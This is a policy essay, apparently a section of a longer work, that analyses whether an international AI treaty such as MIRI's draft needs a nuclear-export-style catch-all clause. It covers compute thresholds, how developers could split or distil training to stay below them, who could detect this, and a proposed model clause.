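Iraq got around the early nuclear control lists by buying goods that weren't on them. AI developers would have a similar incentive to work around a treaty, especially one that bans large training runs instead of regulating them. A company that trains a model with more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can accept the extra duties and continue. Under a ban, anyone who wants a more capable model has to build it without exceeding the compute limit, so the work that most worries the treaty's members would shift to training runs below that limit.

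The fullest treaty text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They wrote it for a coalition led by the United States and China. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It sets three limits on training:

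- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the training that follows a model's first long stage. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training.
- Before a run of more than 10^22 FLOP, the government concerned must report it to the treaty's technical body, with all the code and data. The run then needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

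Below 10^22 FLOP, Article IV allows training "without oversight or approval".

Other articles apply below that figure. Article V forbids anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university lab has a cluster of about that size, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Owners of smaller sets may not network them into a larger one or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring.

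Article VIII restricts some research regardless of how much compute it uses. It covers training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for superintelligent systems, and methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Governments must not fund, host or provide chips for prohibited research.

Article I comes closest to a catch-all, since it commits each government not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". But it binds only governments, and a cloud provider or an engineer could not tell from it when to report something.

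Even with these provisions, a small cluster could exceed the cap on post-training, which is 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at a realistic speed, take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, to show that reaching the banned level on undeclared chips would be impractical. But the same cluster would reach the post-training cap in 73 days. The draft also has no rule for adding up successive runs. Unless officials treated the series as a single run, a developer could give an existing model twelve more rounds of training at 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, pass the cap in under three months and report none of them.

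Better methods would widen the gap. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10^22 FLOP will achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^24 today. That would take about two and a half years at sixfold a year, and about 20 months at sixteenfold, MIRI's median rate. The research restrictions are meant to slow this progress, but the authors concede that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective.

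Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with 10^22 FLOP appear harmless for now. A treaty with a reporting threshold that low would have little need for a catch-all clause in its first year or two, but a treaty whose only threshold was 10^25 FLOP would need one from the start.

Most other proposals are less detailed. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that they generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do, and it describes a dispute over whether to count the compute used after pre-training. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes the number of a model's parameters in its threshold. That would help catch a large model trained with little compute, but it could miss a model distilled from a stronger one, which is often small.

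Proposals modelled on the IAEA tend to set thresholds by capability as well as compute. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, they want the UN to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Such a threshold would in principle cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but somebody would first have to find the model and test it.

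An opinion article from the same weeks, The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, proposes IAEA-style verification only for the most capable systems, based on compute monitoring. Under a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, inspectors also look for nuclear material that states have not declared, and may interview a plant's operators. An AI agency that monitored only the largest declared training runs would have no equivalent search for undeclared activity.

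### Who could notice

The manufacturer of the 379 mm pumps is separate from the buyer. It has its own records and reputation, and its government has no stake in the buyer's weapons programme, so someone outside the programme has a reason to ask about an order that looks odd.

A developer that already owns its chips can start a training run without ordering anything. It may have bought them for another purpose, and the same chips can train a translation program or a system that the treaty bans. The largest difference between nuclear trade and AI development is that no seller is involved when the covered activity begins, so no seller can become suspicious. A catch-all clause for AI therefore has to assign the exporter's job of noticing suspicious uses to someone else.

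| Who could stand in | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | The buyer, the quantity and any repeat orders | What the chips do after delivery |
| Cloud providers | How many chips a customer rents, and for how long | The customer's purpose |
| Data-centre operators | Power use, heat and network traffic | What kind of model the customer is training |
| Firms that sell access to a strong model | A customer collecting answers in bulk | What the customer does with the answers |
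| The developer's own staff | The purpose, the data and the methods | Work that partner firms do |

AI chips typically last only a few years, so developers have to buy replacements, which gives chip sellers repeated chances to check them. Data-centre operators can often tell training from ordinary use because, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does.

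These signs are clearest for large projects, which a compute threshold already covers. A customer that rents 16 chips for five days looks like thousands of others, so cloud providers, like sellers of ordinary pumps, will often have no grounds for suspicion. For small runs, the best witnesses are the developer's staff, as at TE Connectivity, where an employee exposed the deception.

These witnesses may be few enough for officials to know many of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. The group outside those companies is much larger, with about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and millions who have basic technical knowledge. As methods improve, people in this larger group would do more of the work worth reporting.

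### When the witness and the developer share a government

Governments can impose duties on outsiders. The American statement of May 2025 already covers cloud providers that know a customer is training a model for a weapons programme in certain countries. Enforcement is harder when the developer, its suppliers, its staff and the regulator are all in one country.

If a private company is hiding its work from its own government, the duty to report can work much as it does in nuclear trade. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading AI laboratories as able to alter global security faster than states can design regulations. A government that shares this worry has its own reasons to want the reports and to punish companies that withhold them.

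If the government runs the project or quietly tolerates it, a report about it goes to the officials who want to keep it secret. Export control largely avoids this problem because the exporting country can enforce it. A Dutch court, for example, convicted Euroturbine over sales to Iran. An AI clause has the same advantage only where the work crosses a border.

AI development often crosses borders. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A developer may also rent chips abroad. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each crossing gives another government a person or company it can question. But a state with its own chip industry and a stock of chips could train models for years without any cross-border dealings.

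In that case, the treaty needs to let people report violations without going through the national authority. The MIRI draft lets employees, contractors, suppliers and others report to the technical body confidentially or anonymously, forbids retaliation and offers them asylum. According to MIRI, neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards would protect an informant whose own government retaliated.

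The draft protects people who report but doesn't require anyone to report. That is the right choice for staff, because an engineer in a secret state laboratory might face prison for speaking, and making silence an offence too would help nobody. A chip seller or cloud provider is better able to take on a duty to report, because it has lawyers, records and other customers. The draft already lists suppliers among those it protects, so requiring them to report would be a modest change.

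### Defining the activity

The NSG defines nuclear explosive activity broadly, but everything in the definition concerns a nuclear explosive device, and experts from rival governments could agree on whether something is such a device.

The MIRI draft defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that "substantially increase the risk of an artificial superintelligence being created". Superintelligence does not exist, and the draft identifies it by what it could do to humanity. A cloud provider cannot judge whether a customer's run substantially raises the risk of creating it. The draft sensibly addresses this by referring to its detailed articles on training, chips and research, but only the vague phrase covers activities those articles omit.

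Vagueness is therefore a much more serious objection for AI than for nuclear trade. Two ways of defining the activity would reduce it.

A treaty can define an activity by its purpose when the purpose is specific enough. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in combat. Evading a compute threshold is a similarly specific purpose for a training method, and a project's own records may show it. Investigators could cite, for example, a manager's note that each run must stay under 10^22 FLOP so that nobody has to report the project.

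A treaty could also cover any project that aims to match one of a few existing models, chosen as references, with less compute than the threshold. The treaty body would choose the references and publish a set of tests for the comparison. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will do before training it, so a developer might still match a reference by accident. But most developers have a target, and they usually tell their staff and investors what it is.

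The references would need revision, just as a FLOP threshold does. As methods improve, ordinary models will match an old reference, and the treaty body will have to retire it or accept far more reports. But it can base that decision on what the abilities allow people to do, which a FLOP count does not measure.

Neither definition is as precise as "nuclear explosive device", but the nuclear term is also hard to apply where weapons and civil work overlap. American regulators dealt with this by naming types of plant in their rule, and published tests and named models would serve the same purpose for AI.

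### Whether states would apply it alike

Nuclear experience counts most heavily against the claim that states would apply the duty in the same way. Paragraph 5 of the NSG guidelines leaves the knowledge standard to each government, and even EU member states disagree on whether suspicion is enough to trigger the duty. Such differences would matter more for AI, because a customer can move a job to a cloud provider in another country much faster than a nuclear buyer can find a new pump-maker.

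A treaty could remove some of the variation by setting a single knowledge standard. It could also bind its members, which the NSG guidelines do not. Paragraph 5 uses the word "should". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects to "should" and "believe" in the White House's voluntary AI accord of September 2026 because nobody can show that a signatory has broken them. Its author, who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government, prefers "will" or "shall".

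Better drafting cannot make states willing to agree to a treaty. The United States and China did not sign the September call for control of frontier models. At the UN Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI, The Indian Express reported. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes the whole idea, and its argument starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power.

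*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly, which would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. These objections apply to any strong AI treaty, and a catch-all clause adds little to them. If the two leading powers agreed on a compute cap, they would already have overcome most of their reluctance to accept the clause.

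Political misuse is a more specific danger. A rule that depends on suspicion gives governments an excuse to question whomever they like, and its scope can grow. China's catch-all, for example, already extends well beyond weapons. An unfriendly government could use an AI clause to delay a foreign competitor's project or obtain its trade secrets.

The MIRI draft treats unauthorised development that violates Article IV's limits as aimed at superintelligence. Article XII allows cyber or military action, as a last resort, on "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build it. If negotiators added a catch-all to Article IV, a small laboratory that failed to file a form could be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence. The catch-all therefore belongs in its own article, which should state explicitly that a breach is not evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence.

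### Four alternatives

A lower reporting tier does most of what people want from a catch-all without relying on anyone's suspicion. The MIRI draft's threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover every honest developer working between that figure and the ban at 10^24. But the draft would require them to hand over all code and data and wait for inspectors from two governments, which amounts to a licence. A short notification for runs in the lower part of the range would be less burdensome, and officials would still learn who is working there. Some projects will fall below the reporting threshold however low it is set.

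A treaty should count compute cumulatively, so that developers cannot avoid a limit by training in successive runs or dividing a project among firms. The NSG's yearly total for deuterium works this way, and a treaty could add up all the training that a model receives from any firm. The difficulty is how far back to count. Many developers adapt published models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. If the original compute counted, a ban at 10^24 would cover every small adaptation, down to a hospital's fine-tuning run. If only new compute counted, distillation and fine-tuning would again appear to use little compute. The draft's separate cap on post-training is a reasonable compromise, but it needs an explicit rule that successive runs count together.

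**Designation by the treaty body** would work like the European Commission's power to designate single models. The MIRI draft comes close to this for reported runs, since the technical body can order a pause in any run, or class of runs, that shows worrying abilities. For runs below 10^22 FLOP, the body has no such power over a single developer and could only lower the threshold for everyone. Designating one project would be fairer to other developers, but someone would have to tell the body that the project exists.

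**Revising the threshold faster** keeps the rule simple. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has revised some of its limits slowly. Its 2010–13 overhaul raised the maximum diameter in its gas centrifuge entries from 400 mm to 650 mm, but the group did not fully align the range for composite tubes, which can be made into rotors, until after changes at its 2022 plenary. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an early draft treaty, would have states meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's director could change a threshold with immediate effect for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

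Thirty days is fast enough to keep up with any trend described so far. But each cut to the threshold brings in everyone working just above the new line, whatever they are doing. At 10^21 FLOP, a university's 16 chips would reach the threshold in under 18 hours. MIRI's researchers expect that ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous if progress continues, and they do not think governments should monitor those, so there is a limit to how far the threshold can be lowered as methods improve.

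All four are easier to apply than a catch-all, and a treaty should include them first. A catch-all adds a duty for anyone who already knows that a project is evading the numerical thresholds. It also gives officials legal grounds to act on what that person tells them.

### A model clause

A clause that takes account of the nuclear experience could read as follows, with "the threshold" meaning the lowest figure at which the treaty already requires a report:

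1. Each Party shall require anyone who directs a training run below the threshold, or who supplies chips, computing services or access to an AI model for one, to notify its national authority on learning that the run has either of these purposes:
   - (a) producing a general-purpose model that matches a reference model on the treaty body's published tests;
   - (b) keeping a larger project below the threshold by dividing it.
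2. A supplier that suspects such a purpose shall make reasonable enquiries. It shall notify the authority if the answers do not remove the suspicion.
3. The authority or the treaty body may inform a person that a particular run needs authorisation. It shall give reasons, and the notice shall lapse after 90 days unless it renews the notice.
4. The authority shall pass each notification to the treaty body within five working days. The run may proceed after ten working days unless the authority objects.
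5. Staff may report directly to the treaty body, and Parties shall protect them from retaliation.
6. Purpose (a) does not apply to runs of less than 10^20 FLOP.
7. A breach of this article is not in itself evidence of an attempt to build a system that the treaty bans.

The duty to enquire comes from British law. The rule that every notification goes to one body follows from the earlier arithmetic on split orders. The ten-day limit protects developers from the open-ended wait that Article 4 of the EU regulation allows. The figures are starting points for negotiation.

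A university research group trains a small language model with 5 × 10^19 FLOP to study how it learns grammar. One H100 could do this in about 14 hours. The run is under the floor in point 6 and is not part of a larger project, so nobody has a duty.

Without the floor, this group's director and thousands of others would have to consider whether their models might match a reference, though the answer would plainly be no. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on the use of AI can be as onerous as rules on the models themselves, and often much more so. A floor removes most of that burden at little risk for some years. If efficiency improves sixteenfold a year, it would be a little over three years before a run of 10^20 FLOP could match what 10^24 achieves today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it would be more than eight.

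If the group then discovers a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the clause still does not apply, because the purpose is knowledge. The NSG similarly exempts "basic scientific research" from its technology controls. In AI, such a discovery may matter more than any single model, since it lowers the compute that everyone needs. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict the research itself. That is a far more restrictive measure than a catch-all, and negotiators should debate it separately.

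A company could buy access to a leading model, collect millions of its answers and use them to train its own general-purpose model with 5 × 10^21 FLOP. The run would take 16 H100s less than four days, and the company would not have to report it under the MIRI draft unless officials treated the method as one designed to evade the thresholds.

Under the clause, the company must notify if it aims to match a reference model. Distillation also involves a second party that is otherwise missing, because the firm selling access to the stronger model can see that a customer is unusual. If the seller becomes suspicious, it must ask what the customer will use the model's answers for. A customer building a spam filter can say so, and the inquiry ends because a spam filter is not a general-purpose model.

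The arrangement fails if anybody can download the stronger model. No seller is involved, and only the company's staff know what the company is doing. The Indian Express reports that downloadable Chinese models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. The clause still puts the duty on the company, but outsiders are unlikely to notice a breach.

Four subsidiaries of one company, each in a different country, could take turns training the same model. If each uses 9 × 10^21 FLOP, the total is 3.6 × 10^22, but no single run reaches the reporting threshold. Any subsidiary director who knows the plan must notify the treaty body under purpose (b), and so must the parent company's manager who directs the project. One notification is enough to reveal the whole project, because it has to describe how the project is divided.

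Affiliated firms share an owner and usually a plan, unlike the ten pump-makers, none of whom had any reason to know about the others. Independent contractors would be more like the pump-makers, so the clause would work less well against them. Passing a model from firm to firm also saves no time. To go faster, the firms would have to train in parallel at several sites, and the draft restricts research into methods that would make that possible outside monitored facilities.

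The table compares the measures on the same three cases, taking 10^22 FLOP as the reporting line.

| Measure | University run, 5 × 10^19 | Distilled model, 5 × 10^21 | Four firms, 9 × 10^21 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting tier at 10^22 | No duty | Missed | Missed |
| Cumulative counting | No duty | Covered only if the stronger model's compute counts | Covered if the firms report honestly |
| Designation | No duty | Covered once officials hear of it | Covered once officials hear of it |
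| Lowering the line to 10^21 | No duty | Covered | Each run covered |
| Catch-all clause | No duty | Covered if the company aims at a reference model | Covered |

Lowering the threshold works well here only because the cases are known in advance. It would also cover every other run between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, including many that raise no concern.

### Whether anyone could check

A duty that nobody can verify may do more harm than good between rivals. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty that governments concluded that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. AI treaty negotiators could likewise exempt small training runs.

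The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory, far more than either side discussed in 1963. But the United States and China must both approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Finding the right site would be harder still, because the runs that a catch-all concerns need 16 or fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100s, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips.

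The comparison with underground tests only partly holds, because governments carried out all nuclear tests, whereas a small training run may be the work of a company whose own government would want to stop it. In that case, the clause can work without foreign inspectors, as nuclear catch-alls do. But it gives member states very little assurance about one another's secret projects, so negotiators should not accept looser limits on chips in exchange for it.
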